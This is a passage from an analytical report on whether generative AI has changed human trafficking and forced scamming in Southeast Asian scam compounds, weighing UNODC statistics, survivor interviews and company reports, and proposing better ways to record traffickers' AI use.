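Forced criminality seems the form of trafficking most likely to show an effect of AI, because it includes forced scamming. It grew from about 1% of detected victims in 2014 to 8% in 2024. However, Scoop's *Poverty, Conflict And Climate Fuel Spike In Trafficking Victims* (2024), which covers UNODC's previous report, already gives 8% for 2022. Unless UNODC has revised that number, the whole increase came before ChatGPT could have contributed, and the share has been flat since. The category also includes victims forced to steal,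 grow cannabis or sell drugs.

### Why these figures cannot show an effect of AI

The figures count the victims authorities find, and authorities may be getting better at finding them. Convictions for trafficking rose by 24% between 2022 and 2024. According to 24.kg's *Number of human trafficking victims rises in Central Asia* (2026), UNODC takes this as a sign that countries have become better at detecting and prosecuting the crime. Detections can also rise because more countries are looking. UNODC's previous report attributed part of the global rise in child victims to more detections in sub-Saharan Africa.

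The number of cases in each category of trafficking also depends on how authorities classify them. In January 2026, a 22-year-old Ukrainian escaped from a gang in Warsaw that had recruited him with a fraudulent "call centre" job. Police arrested 22 people and identified nine Ukrainian victims. The OSCE presents this as a cyber scam case, but the Polish authorities recorded the victims under forced labour. If Poland and its neighbours began to record such cases as forced criminality, that category would grow without any change in what traffickers did.

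Most people in scam compounds probably never enter the official figures. Infobae's *La detección mundial de niñas explotadas sexualmente aumentó un 78% desde 2019* (2026) reports an estimate of about 300,000 workers in the scam centres of mainland Southeast Asia. Governments worldwide detected only about 277,000 victims of all kinds of trafficking over the report's whole period. Some of the 300,000 are there willingly, but the comparison suggests we can learn little from official counts about the places where evidence of AI use is strongest. The flat 8% share is therefore poor evidence that forced scamming has stopped growing.

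UNODC offers other explanations for the rise in girl victims. The Straits Times quotes it on "growing socio-economic vulnerabilities affecting families and the erosion of social cohesion", alongside the use of social media and messaging apps. In the court cases UNODC studied, the main risks for girls were a lack of parental care and relatives who took part in the crime, and a chatbot is of little use to a trafficker who already has a relative's help.

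The hardest problem is the lack of a comparison group. Chatbots spread to most of the world within months, so researchers cannot easily compare countries where traffickers had them with similar countries where they did not. This also limits what researchers can conclude from the slowdown after 2022. AI may have made no difference, or detections might have fallen if traffickers' use of AI had not kept them level. The figures fit both explanations equally well.

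### Whether translation has widened the pool of recruits

The most specific claim about AI and victims' profiles comes from the 2024 brief by the OSCE and the Bali Process Regional Support Office. The brief asserts that recruiters can now reach communities whose languages they do not speak, and that recruits' own language skills have become "less critical" because software can translate for them, a point C4ADS repeats.

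Recent job adverts count against the brief's explanation that the recruitment pool is widening because recruits' language skills matter less. UNODC's July 2026 assessment of organised crime in Southeast Asia, quoted in The Eastleigh Voice's *UN warns South-East Asia's organised crime networks now global, tech‑driven* (2026), found "growing efforts to widen the recruitment pool toward Europe and North America". But the adverts were for speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Spanish, Italian, French, Swedish, Norwegian or English, so the pool is widening partly because operators want particular languages.

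Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026) also notes that AI translation has made new audiences easier to reach, while the adverts for speakers of particular languages continue. Software translates German and Spanish well, so the operators may want native speakers for phone calls, or for knowledge of local banks and habits. Translation may still have reduced the need for language skills among workers who only type.

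Descriptions of the victims have not changed much either. In August 2023, OHCHR described many of them as well educated, computer-literate and multilingual, according to Scoop's *Hundreds Of Thousands Trafficked To Work As Online Scammers In SE Asia*. In July 2026, ICAT described them as often educated and digitally skilled people who "speak different languages". Amy Pope of IOM gave a similar description that month, according to PBS News' *Criminal gangs increasingly lure victims to work in online scam centers*. If translation had made such skills unnecessary, one would expect more reports of recruits who lacked them. However, these descriptions are impressions and may be skewed, because a captive who speaks English and knows how to contact an embassy is more likely to reach the people who compile them.

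Whether AI has extended recruiters' reach is harder to judge. INTERPOL wrote in June 2025 that most victims had at first been Chinese speakers from Asia, but that over the past three years victims had also come from South America, Western Europe and East Africa. The timing roughly fits the spread of chatbots, but it also fits the simpler explanation that compounds had begun to defraud people in more countries and needed staff who could talk to them. OHCHR had already described victims from Africa in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release.

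Recruiters can also cross a language barrier without AI, either by hiring a local agent, as in the case of the Kenyan survivor Duncan Okindo, or by using a language they share with the recruit. UNODC's 2026 report includes Tajik victims approached by recruiters operating in Eastern Europe, and both sides may have spoken Russian.

Counts of nationalities cannot show whether AI has changed how many people are trafficked, or whom. UN News reports that IOM helped victims from 39 countries between 2022 and 2025, OHCHR gives 66 countries for the scam workforce, and UNODC gives at least 80. These figures cover different groups of people, so they do not form a trend. A cumulative count of nationalities also cannot fall, and it includes each nationality once, whether it represents one person or a thousand.

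To confirm the claim, researchers would need to know when each victim was recruited, their nationality and schooling, the languages they could read, the languages they worked in, and the language their recruiter used. If the brief is right, a growing share of workers recruited since 2022 should have written to targets in languages they could not read, and the average level of schooling should have fallen. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, the Malayalam speaker who wrote to a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, fits the first prediction but is only one case. OHCHR's own interviews could not provide a comparison of earlier and later recruits, because 17 of its 19 survivors entered the compounds in 2023 or later.

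Human Trafficking Search's *Women directly in the sites of cyber-slavery traffickers thanks to AI* cites experts as saying that AI is leading traffickers to target women. One plausible reason is that face-swap software needs a real person in front of the camera. Brownie2019's *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal*, a forum post that passes on reporting by WIRED, describes adverts for people to make around a hundred live video calls a day. But the post calls these people professional scammers, and an advert does not show whether the person who answered it could leave. OHCHR still found in 2026 that most compound workers were men. The OSCE found that 12% of its 82 suspicious adverts targeted a particular gender, mostly for online gaming and hospitality jobs. That is too few adverts to show a shift towards women.

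### Whether AI replaces trafficked workers or raises demand for them

Most of the work in a romance scam is typing, so some researchers expect AI to take it over. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people from inside scam compounds, conducted between 2022 and 2025. Of the interviewees, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 were more senior, including team leaders and AI specialists. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with targets and built trust. The other 13% ran the operation, laundered money and took over each target when it was time to extract large sums.

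If software could do all of the 87%, that division would need about 39 people instead of 300, and few of those left would be captives. But the researchers found no compound that had fully automated the trust-building stage. Insiders told them the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying AI companies for automated access to their models.

That finding is compatible with the team's other finding that workers used ChatGPT daily, as reported by all 34 insiders asked about AI from late 2024 onwards. The operator pays almost nothing for software when a captive worker pastes messages into an ordinary chatbot account, and pays for automated access only when the software runs the conversations itself. Cheap AI can therefore make captive workers more productive before it replaces them. Prices have been falling, however, so the insiders' answer may not hold for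 long.

Experts disagree about how this will affect trafficking. In *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia’s scam complexes* (Ang, 2025), Ling Li, a researcher on scam compounds, says that AI already writes and sends the first messages in some centres and may eventually take over the later steps. She worries that governments will lose interest in the compounds once fewer of their own citizens are held there. Li also co-wrote the interview study, so her remarks and the study count as one source. Stephanie Baroud, an analyst at INTERPOL, replies in the same article that the networks would use their trafficking routes for other purposes, and that AI "will simply reshape what we are seeing".

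Li and Baroud are partly answering different questions, since Li is talking about jobs in scam compounds and Baroud about trafficking as a whole. Both could be right if compounds emptied and the same recruiters began supplying brothels or factories. Baroud's prediction is reasonable because recruiters with contacts and forged papers would look for other customers, but those customers would not necessarily want as many people.

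In 2024, the OSCE and the Bali Process Regional Support Office expected deepfakes to increase trafficking in the short term by making scams more profitable, but thought automation might reduce it later. The net effect depends on whether the volume of scamming grows faster than the amount each worker can handle. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

| Situation | Chats per worker | Total chats | Workers needed |
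|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| AI doubles capacity, same volume | 200 | 10,000 | 50 |
| AI doubles capacity, volume doubles | 200 | 20,000 | 100 |
| AI doubles capacity, volume triples | 200 | 30,000 | 150 |

The volume of chats might triple because AI makes it profitable to approach people who were previously not worth a worker's time, such as those who have small savings or speak an uncommon language. The last row stops applying once software can run a conversation without a person, because extra chats then require more computing power but no additional captives.

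The scam industry has certainly grown. UNODC put losses in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand at $88 billion to $114 billion in 2025, compared with an estimate of $18 billion to $38 billion for 2023. The upper figure is three times as high and the lower one nearly five times. But losses don't show how many chats took place, since they would triple with no extra workers if each target lost three times as much.

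There is no sign yet that compound operators have stopped needing workers. About 7,000 victims left compounds on the border between Thailand and Myanmar in just over two weeks in February 2025. A year later, OHCHR noted reports that new recruits quickly replaced workers released in such raids. UNODC was still finding adverts for staff in July 2026. McPherson, who covered the UNODC assessment for Reuters, reports that the agency expects criminals to adopt AI agents that find and deceive targets with less supervision. Steady recruitment shows that operators still want workers, but not whether they want more or fewer than they would have without AI. OHCHR also cautions that data on the workforce are poor because the authorities often fail to screen the people they release.

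Recruitment fees could be a better guide, because they change with demand. UNODC reports fees of $500 to $7,000 for each person delivered. Even at $7,000, a worker held for a year costs the operator less than $20 a day in recruitment fees, before food, guards and bribes, which helps explain why insiders considered captives cheap. Fees should fall if AI is replacing workers and rise if it is increasing demand for them, but a single undated range from a few investigations can't show whether they have changed. Fees for speakers of particular languages would also help test the translation claim. If compounds paid much more in 2022 for a Norwegian speaker than for someone who spoke only English, and the gap has since closed, translation software would be a likely reason.

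### What a sound test would compare

A before-and-after count from one compound could easily mislead. Suppose two compounds each hold 1,000 workers, and one gives its workers chatbots. A year later, after police pressure on both, the one with chatbots holds 900 people and the other holds 700. Judging by the first compound alone, AI seems to have eliminated 100 jobs, but a comparison of the two suggests that it kept 200 people captive who would otherwise have left.

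The comparison works only if the two compounds would have changed in the same way without AI. That is doubtful if the one that bought AI software first was also richer or had better protection from the police. Researchers would have to match compounds on size, location and exposure to raids, and include several that adopted AI at different times. They would also need to count new recruits, not just the people present, because a compound that keeps each worker for two years instead of one traffics half as many people to maintain the same workforce. They should count willing staff separately.

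Compounds that don't use AI may now be hard to find, since all 34 insiders described daily use. The most useful period to study is probably 2023 and early 2024, when only some compounds had adopted chatbots. Survivors from those years could still say when the software arrived and how many people worked in the room before and after.

Researchers could test the claim about translation by comparing language communities instead of compounds. Older translation software handled some languages well and others badly. If chatbots helped recruiters reach new communities, the number of victims should have risen faster after 2022 among speakers of the languages handled badly, perhaps including Amharic, than among people of similar income whose languages were handled well. Ethiopians are among the largest groups of victims IOM has helped, but its total covers 2022 to 2025 as a whole, so it does not show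 whether recruiters reached them before or after the software improved.

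## Why so few cases are confirmed

A trafficker who uses a chatbot leaves a record somewhere. The use becomes a confirmed case only if several people notice that record and pass it on, and most of them have no reason to look for it.

### From the first message to a conviction

In a hypothetical case, a recruiter in Cambodia has a chatbot write an advert in Nepali for a data-entry job in Bangkok. A 24-year-old man in Kathmandu answers, and the recruiter pastes his questions into the chatbot and sends back its replies. The man flies out and is held captive in a scam compound for seven months. After his release, he talks to a charity and then to the police, who arrest the recruiter when he visits Nepal. A court convicts the recruiter of trafficking. His chatbot account contained direct evidence of AI use from the first day, but the court file may not mention it.

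Victims are the first people who could notice the AI, but they probably can't tell. They see a well-written advert and sensible answers, which a competent human recruiter could also have sent. Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed scam compound insiders, also ran an experiment in which 22 volunteers were told they would text two people on WhatsApp for a week. One of the two was a language model with added typos and delays. Some volunteers briefly doubted that it was human, usually because it seemed to know so much. On average, though, the volunteers trusted it more than the real person, and 46% tried an app it recommended, compared with 18% for the human. They were making friends, not looking for work, so the percentages do not apply to recruitment. But a job applicant sees far less text than they did, and so probably has less chance of noticing an AI.

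In the invented case, the charity's interviewer could ask about software, but she has more urgent questions about injuries, debts and passports. Gressel and colleagues began their interviews in 2022 but added questions about AI only in late 2024. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily. Some of the growth in reported use was real, since the researchers found that language models became the main writing tool in 2024. But earlier interviewees may have used chatbots without being asked about it, and the team cannot replay those interviews because it did not record them, to protect the interviewees. Even if the charity's interviewer asked directly about AI, the man could tell her only about the AI he used himself, not the AI used to recruit him.

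The police then have to examine the recruiter's phone or online account, which holds the chatbot history and is often in another country. The victim's phone, if his captors returned it, contains only the finished messages. Many investigations never reach the recruiter. Edi Mujaj, who heads the trafficking unit at the Council of the Baltic Sea States, says that authorities are good at identifying victims but that investigations "often stop there". The council has written a guide to help police go further. Only law enforcement and similar bodies can get it, so outsiders do not know whether it includes instructions to look for chatbot histories.

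If the police do seize the recruiter's phone, the prosecutor needs messages that prove deception. A false promise of a job in Bangkok proves it equally well whether a person or a program wrote it. Mentioning the chatbot would give the defence one more fact to dispute. If the victim is 17, the prosecutor does not have to prove deception, so the job advert might never come up in court.

Finally, someone enters the conviction in a database. Lucente (2026), in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, the trend bulletin of the UN's crime research institute, writes that police and victim data "are not structured to capture AI use". A detective may have typed "used ChatGPT" in a notes box, but national totals come from fields such as the victim's age and the type of exploitation. In a set of slides titled *Human Trafficking & Two Sides of Artificial Intelligence*, the researcher Julia Muraszkiewicz advised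 policymakers to start a coordinated database of criminals' AI use, which suggests that she knew of none.

Courts examine the recruiter's methods in only a small share of trafficking cases. UNODC's 2026 report covers about 277,000 detected victims and just over 15,000 convicted traffickers, according to *Фалшиви обяви за работа и изкуствен интелект* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. That is roughly one convicted trafficker for every 18 detected victims, but one trafficker can have many victims, so the ratio isn't the share of cases that end in conviction.

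### Why spotting AI-written adverts does not help

Investigators can't rely on software that detects AI-written text to identify traffickers' job adverts. Even if the software never made a mistake, it would also flag adverts from honest employers who use AI.

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. In this example, traffickers post 1 in 1,000 job adverts, and AI writes 60% of their adverts and 50% of honest ones.

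| Out of 100,000 adverts | Traffickers' | Honest | Chance that one is a trafficker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adverts | 100 | 99,900 | 0.10% |
| Written by AI | 60 | 49,950 | 0.12% |
| Not written by AI | 40 | 49,950 | 0.08% |

Learning that AI wrote an advert raises the chance that it is a trafficker's from 0.10% to 0.12%, a factor of about 1.2 (60% divided by 50%). An investigator who followed up every AI-written advert would look at about 50,000 to find 60 traffickers' adverts, and would miss the other 40. Even if every trafficker used AI, the chance would be only 0.20%.

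The result depends heavily on how many honest employers use AI. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimated that language models had written or modified only 3–4% of LinkedIn vacancies, though the share approached 10% in engineering and sales. If 4% of honest adverts were AI-written, an AI-written advert would be a better lead, but it would still have only a 1.5% chance of being a trafficker's.

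More recent figures are much closer to the 50% in the table. ZipRecruiter's *More Jobs, Higher Bar* (2026) reports that 40% of employers use AI to write job descriptions. In an online study described by MIT Sloan, about 75% of employers chose an AI draft when the site offered one, and most posted it unedited. Those posts were 15% less likely to lead to a hire, partly because the tool encouraged employers with no real interest in hiring to post jobs. A polished advert with no real job behind it may therefore come from an employer who isn't serious about hiring rather than from a trafficker.

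Real detectors also make mistakes. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. They used one of their two detectors only on English pages, because it had caught 15% of the AI text in a multilingual test. They also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters, and many job adverts on Telegram are shorter than that. A detector could easily miss a short advert in Nepali or Amharic.

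Anti-trafficking campaigns have made similar mistakes with other weak signs. Human Rights Watch (2024) criticised a US government campaign that told hotels to train housekeepers to report guests who asked for extra towels or rented rooms by the hour. Some trafficking victims do these things, but so do many other people, and the reports disproportionately affected poor, racialised and transgender sex workers.

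An AI detector is more useful once the police know that an advert came from a trafficker. They no longer have to pick the trafficker out from thousands of honest employers, so a positive result would be some evidence that the trafficker used AI, though their chat history would be much better evidence.

### Encryption, local models and resold accounts

Recruiters move their conversations to apps that often use end-to-end encryption, so the company running the app may know who contacted whom but cannot read the messages. An AI company can read what a recruiter asked for but does not know who received the result. Linking the two requires combining information from both companies, as OpenAI and WhatsApp did to some extent in the Poipet case. Police can still read messages on a phone they have unlocked, so encryption makes it harder to find traffickers more than to convict them.

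Scam compounds also hide where their workers are. Of the 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI, 30 described using VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach ChatGPT. An AI company that looked for suspicious accounts in Myanmar would miss a worker who appeared to be in Singapore. But managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, so their requests went to ChatGPT, where OpenAI had some chance of noticing them.

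Automatic filters are unlikely to detect traffickers' messages. The same team ran romance-scam conversations through three widely used content filters, which flagged none of them because the messages looked friendly and harmless. A recruiter's answers about salary and visas would look at least as harmless.

If a recruiter runs an open-weight model on his laptop, the only record of it is on that machine and is lost when he wipes it or throws it away. The OSCE and the Bali Process Regional Support Office warned that a criminal could also move a chat history between models, online or offline, so that each company would see only part of it, though they had not observed this. Resold access also hides the customer, as in Anthropic's dating-app case.

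### Fear, prosecution and delay

Survivors may have good reasons to say nothing. Jennifer Gentile Long heads an American organisation that advises prosecutors on trafficking cases. In AEquitas' *Artificial Intelligence and the Fight Against Human Trafficking*, she says that threats, trauma and distrust of the justice system make it difficult or impossible for some victims to take part in investigations. She adds that identifying victims as defendants "shuts everything down".

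The threat of prosecution makes evidence about AI use especially hard to get. A worker who tells the police that he used ChatGPT to court 40 strangers is describing how he committed fraud, so a lawyer might advise him to keep quiet. James Ford, a British diplomat, warned the OSCE in October 2026 that victims may first come to the authorities' attention as suspected offenders, according to FCDO's *Tackling human trafficking through cross-border, digital and financial co-operation*. If the police treat the worker as an ordinary fraudster, they may well search his computer and find the chatbot history, but they would then record the AI use in a fraud case, with no mention that he was a captive.

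Trials also lag years behind the crimes. For its 2024 global report, UNODC analysed more than 1,000 court cases decided between 2012 and 2023. ChatGPT was available for only the last 13 months of that period. To appear in the sample, a trafficker who used it would have had to commit the crime, be caught and receive a judgment within that time. These cases therefore provide almost no evidence about whether traffickers use chatbots. Some countries are slower than others. Council of Europe experts recently expressed concern about the length of trafficking proceedings in Latvia and asked for more staff for specialised police and prosecutors, the Latvian news site Jauns reported.

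Even when somebody records both the AI use and the trafficking, the case may be hard to find. OpenAI published the Poipet network as a scam operation. Anthropic counts child-safety reports about trafficking in the same category as those about grooming and enticement. Lucente finds a similar problem in research on scam compounds, where the evidence is split between specialists in trafficking, cybercrime and labour exploitation. A fraud unit may have the chat logs while a trafficking unit has the survivor's statement, and neither may know about the other's evidence.

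### Who gains from alarm and who from silence

Agencies and charities compete for money and attention, and AI attracts both. Siobhán Mullally, the UN's special rapporteur on trafficking, has contrasted the billions invested in AI with the almost complete lack of resources for preventing trafficking, according to GI-TOC's *Can the UN's 2025 anti-trafficking commitments outpace criminal innovation?* An organisation that links its underfunded cause to AI is more likely to be heard. Xinhua reported that UNODC's head, Monica Juma, called for "specialized digital training and resources" when the agency published its 2026 report. FCDO says the OSCE's anti-trafficking office, which co-wrote the 2024 brief on traffickers and AI, faces serious financial and staffing constraints.

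An organization that needs money can still give an accurate warning, and the pressure to raise funds shows more in the publicity for the 2024 brief than in the brief itself. Bali Process RSO announced the brief in *New RSO and OSCE report aims to initiate inter-regional conversation* (2024), which said that criminal groups were "already testing AI's potential" to enhance trafficking. The brief consists mostly of scenarios rather than examples of such tests.

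AI companies have mixed incentives when they report misuse. They look vigilant if they report a network they caught, but not if they report one that used their model unnoticed for two years, so outsiders probably see more of the successes. Companies can also benefit from alarm, however. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses the term "criti-hype" for warnings that make a technology seem more powerful and so help to attract investment. The paper applies the term to predictions of all-powerful AI, and a story about trafficked workers is much worse publicity than those. Still, a company that warns about criminals' skilful use of AI is also advertising what its product can do.

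These incentives affect public warnings more than confirmed cases, because a charity can issue a warning without evidence, while a case requires something like a seized phone. They also make the small number of published cases slightly more informative. An agency that wanted to raise the alarm and had a well-documented case would probably publish it with the names removed. Few have done so, which suggests that most agencies do not have such a case, though they may not have looked for one.

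### Is use rare, or common and unseen?

The thin record could mean that traffickers seldom use generative AI, or that they use it often and nobody writes it down.

Studies of criminal forums give some support to the idea that AI use is rare. Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from the cybercrime underground and found only modest adoption of AI, mainly in activities that criminals had already automated, such as running social media bots, and in some romance scams. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) sorted fraudsters' discussions on Dread, a dark-web forum, into stages. The two stages in which criminals carry out a fraud and extract the money contained only 8 AI-related events out of more than 1,000, and the first of the 8 appeared 18 months after ChatGPT's release.

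Many traffickers also have little need for polished writing. Muraszkiewicz's slides reproduce adverts from a Telegram channel that sold captive workers. One is for a 22-year-old Chinese man whose typing is described as "very slow". The buyers presumably cared about the price and the worker's skills, not how well the advert was written.

But forum posts record what criminals discuss, which may differ from what they do. On Dread, in the stage where AI came up most, posts about AI attracted no more attention than other posts. The researchers concluded that fraudsters there had come to treat AI as routine, and people rarely post about routine tools. Hughes and colleagues also studied the cybercrime underground rather than organised crime groups such as those that run scam compounds, where Gressel and colleagues found daily use of AI.

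The number of known cases doesn't show how common AI use is among traffickers, because nobody knows what share of cases comes to light. Suppose a recruiter's AI use reached the official record only if it passed all five steps in the Nepali example. This is a simplification, since a seized phone could reveal the AI use even if the victim never noticed it. If half the cases passed each step, about 3% would reach the record, and one recorded case would suggest about 30 in total. If only a fifth passed each step, one recorded case would suggest about 3,000.

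The two explanations do make different predictions about what people would find if they looked.

| Check | If use is rare | If use is common but unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Ask survivors forced to recruit others what software they used | Few name a chatbot | Many do |
| Search convicted recruiters' phones for chatbot histories | Most contain nothing relevant | Many contain adverts or replies to applicants |
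| Add an AI field to police case forms and train staff to use it | It stays nearly empty | Entries rise quickly |

The last check could mislead people who saw only the total, because recorded cases could rise sharply after the new field appeared even if traffickers had been using AI in the same way for years. But if careful interviewers and phone examiners kept finding no AI use, it would no longer be reasonable to say that it was merely hidden.

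The interviews about fraud inside scam compounds come close to the first check, and they suggest that AI use was common before anyone asked about it. Nobody has published a similar check on recruiters. Recruiters who work for the compounds probably resemble the scammers in their use of AI, since their employers already use chatbots for fraud, and one network in Poipet used ChatGPT for both fraud and job adverts. A man who recruits his girlfriend or a neighbour's daughter face to face has much less to write, so AI use may well be rare among traffickers like him.

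## How to collect better evidence

Much of the missing evidence about traffickers' use of AI would take little extra work to collect, because charities already interview survivors, police already seize phones and AI companies already review accounts. They would need to ask a few more questions and record the answers in a form that others can count.

### What to ask survivors

Open questions should come first and the word "AI" last. Six would cover most cases:

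1. How did you hear about the job, and do you still have the advert or the messages?
2. Which programs did you use at work, and what did you type into them?
3. Did your own words come back in another language, or did the program write something new?
4. Did you, or anyone you watched, write to new recruits? What did they write with?
5. Did anyone threaten you with a picture or recording, and was it real?
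6. Did you see this yourself, or did someone tell you?

The interviewer can then read out the names of chatbots and note which ones the survivor mentions only after this prompt. Question 4 could add the most evidence, since it applies to survivors whom captors forced to recruit others. The name of a program is worth recording even if the interviewer has never heard of it. C4ADS found KT and the 007TG suite that way.

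### What to look for on a device

A police examiner with a suspect's phone or computer can answer questions that a survivor cannot:

- Who used the device and the AI account, and did they share either?
- Does the device hold a chat history with an AI model, or a model that runs offline?
- Does any text or image in that history match something a victim received?
- Did the user create it before or after the victim first replied?

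Finding the same text in a recruiter's AI chat history and on a victim's phone connects the AI use to the trafficking. If the chat history contains a Nepali job advert dated 3 March, and the victim's phone shows the same wording on 5 March, no one has to infer the link. The dates also show the stage at which the recruiter used the software.

When the history is on a company's servers, police have to request it. Anthropic handles government requests for the content of conversations, other account records and emergency disclosures. Examiners would also benefit from a standard form with these four questions. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *The Human Trafficking Technology Roadmap* (2021) recommended better analysis of seized devices and a shared store of evidence templates for American investigators. It came out before ChatGPT, but the form would fit in that store.

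Police may not have time to collect this evidence. A July 2025 study, summarised on the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Reports & Publications* page, found that British forces were pursuing fewer modern slavery investigations even as the crime grew. Charities may therefore produce answers sooner than forensic laboratories.

### A field in the case file

Answers in an interviewer's notes do not reach national totals. A short set of entries in the case file would make them countable.

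| Entry | Options |
|---|---|
| Checked | Asked or examined, and found; asked or examined, and not found; not checked |
| Tool | Chatbot; image, video or voice generator; face-swap program; translator; unknown; plus the product's name |
| Stage | Recruitment; transport; control; exploitation; handling money |
| User | Trafficker; victim under orders; outside supplier; unknown |
| Evidence of AI use | Direct trace; first-hand testimony; institutional statement |

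The first entry is the most important because, without it, a blank could mean either that the trafficker did not use AI or that nobody asked, and a low total would be impossible to interpret. Projections, the weakest of the four grades of evidence, do not belong in a case file because they do not describe anything that happened.

A caseworker recording the case of Duncan Okindo, the Kenyan who used ChatGPT in KK Park, would enter "found", "chatbot", "exploitation", "victim under orders" and "first-hand testimony" in one row. A second row for his recruitment would probably read "not checked", because his published account does not cover how the Kenyan agency wrote its offers. Separate rows stop readers from counting his case as AI recruitment.

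### Whether anyone has added such a field

The largest public collection of individual trafficking records, the Counter-Trafficking Data Collaborative's Global Synthetic Dataset, has no field for AI use. According to IOM, it combines information on more than 206,000 victims from the records of IOM, the American hotline operator Polaris and three other organisations. beSpacific's *Human trafficking* lists what each row contains: gender, age group, citizenship, country and type of exploitation, length of the trafficking, means of control and year of registration. None of these fields concerns technology. The records also end in 2022, so even if they had a field for AI, it would cover only about a month after ChatGPT's release.

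Adding a field would not be enough if the organisations ask different questions. Older slides on the National Academies website describe how the Collaborative merged its first records using 73 shared variables. IOM's records came from interviews with the people it helped, but Polaris's came from a crisis hotline whose staff did not ask standardised questions. In a merged file, "no AI use" from an interview and a blank from a hotline call would look the same unless somebody recorded which callers were asked.

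The international standard for recording trafficking cases is IOM and UNODC's *International Classification Standard for Administrative Data on Trafficking in Persons* (2023, working version). It arranges its fields in three steps, from essential to optional. The second step covers whether the case was related to cybercrime, and the third covers how the trafficker made contact, with options such as online social networks and advertisements. Its tables for trafficking events have no field for AI, so a romance scammer in a compound would be recorded as "cybercrime-related" whether he used ChatGPT or wrote every message himself.

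The UN Statistical Commission adopted the standard in 2025, which UNODC's *A game changer in the fight against human trafficking* calls a "monumental advance". Governments rebuilding their databases to match it could add the AI entries at the same time. IOM and UNODC suggest collecting the most detailed fields from a small sample of cases, or only from the best-organised front-line agencies. This approach would work well for the AI entries, because 500 cases in which someone always asked about AI are more useful than 50,000 in which the field was optional.

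Some of the standard's existing fields would also help test whether translation software has widened the pool of recruits. The second step includes the victim's first and second languages, level of education and the month the trafficking began. A researcher would still need to know the recruiter's language and the languages the victim had to work in.

Smaller organisations could start with the IOM's *Human Trafficking Case Data Standard*, a free, voluntary format that works even in a spreadsheet. It is meant to change with its users' needs, so a charity could try out a field for AI use without waiting for governments.

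### The British referral system

Since January 2020, decision-makers in Britain's National Referral Mechanism have been able to flag cases involving "county lines" drug gangs, which exploit children. The Home Office's *Modern slavery: National Referral Mechanism and Duty to Notify statistics* (2026) reports 464 flagged referrals between January and March, 8% of the total. A flag for AI use could work the same way, though it would need a "not checked" option, which a simple flag lacks.

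The bulletin does not break down referrals by the technology used. Officials who refer a victim can describe an unusual form of exploitation in a free-text box, but the statistics group these entries as "Not specified or unknown", so a note about a chatbot would not be visible in the published totals. The Home Office's *Upcoming changes to modern slavery statistics* (2026) announced a new layout from August, with figures for the year to date and more flexible tables, but no new field.

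The government can change the form, and EIN's *Home Office launches call for evidence on identification of victims* (2025) reports that it had recently done so to make information easier to upload and the language more sensitive to trauma. The government also asked how to make the system fit for the future, which would have been a good time to propose adding an entry for AI to the form.

### What AI companies could publish

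Child-safety statistics need a separate count for trafficking. Anthropic classed 193 of its child-safety reports as "other", so readers can't tell how many, if any, involved trafficking. Each report was filed for a reason, so counting the trafficking reports separately should take little work. Threat reports could also count trafficking cases involving adults, and give the stage of trafficking and the evidence for it in each case.

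A count also needs a denominator, which here is the number of accounts checked for signs of trafficking. If a company found signs of trafficking in 40 of the 2,000 scam accounts it reviewed one year and in 80 of the 8,000 it reviewed the next, the number of cases would double but the rate would fall from 2% to 1%. A headline about the doubling would be misleading. The total number of banned accounts would be a poor denominator, because companies ban people for many unrelated reasons. Anthropic, for example, can ban users in regions where it does not offer Claude.

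Companies should also report how each case began, because a rise might mean only that WhatsApp had sent more tips.

Researchers need some access to the records behind these counts. For Poipet, one or two researchers could sign a confidentiality agreement, visit OpenAI's premises to read the conversations about detention, and report whether the summary was fair. They would not need to publish any of the conversations.

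Matching records is harder, because neither a shelter nor an AI company should hand over its files. A trusted third party could compare the phone numbers in the Poipet adverts with those of recruiters whom survivors had reported, and tell both sides only about matches. Freedom Collaborative's *A new data approach aims to make forced labour more visible* describes a similar network for forced labour, which its organisers can expand without putting one body in charge. A large shared database, the Traffik Analysis Hub, already exists. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Tech Versus Trafficking*, its more than 650 users, including banks, technology companies, charities and police, have pooled over 9 million data points. However, this is not a count of cases, and two agencies may have entered the same event.

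### What the law requires

Existing laws require companies to report only part of this. In the United States, the REPORT Act requires them to report suspected child sex trafficking, but not the trafficking of adults. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires companies to publish reports on how they moderate content and handle complaints, but the reports do not have to include a figure for traffickers' use of AI. Anthropic publishes such reports for the features of Claude.ai that fall under the Act.

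The Act also lets approved researchers request internal data from services that the European Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines. The researchers must be studying risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content. They could eventually get records from a very popular chatbot this way, but the Act does not require the makers of smaller chatbots to share such data.

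The OSCE and the Bali Process Regional Support Office made the main proposals in 2024. They recommended that governments encourage technology companies to report all misuse of AI in suspected trafficking cases to the authorities, and that laws require large online services to publish what they do about trafficking. The second proposal covers services on which people meet, talk or advertise, so it fits Facebook better than a chatbot with one user per conversation. Lawmakers who want figures from AI companies would have to name those companies in the law.

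ICAT has called on platforms to help preserve digital evidence, with safeguards for privacy and victims' safety, but platforms have no legal duty to follow this call. Of these proposals, it deserves the most attention, because if a company deletes a chat history after banning an account, a survivor who comes forward a year later cannot use it as evidence.

### Sampling court files

Without waiting for new fields, researchers could draw a random sample of trafficking judgments for crimes committed since 2023, read the full files and count how many mention generative AI.

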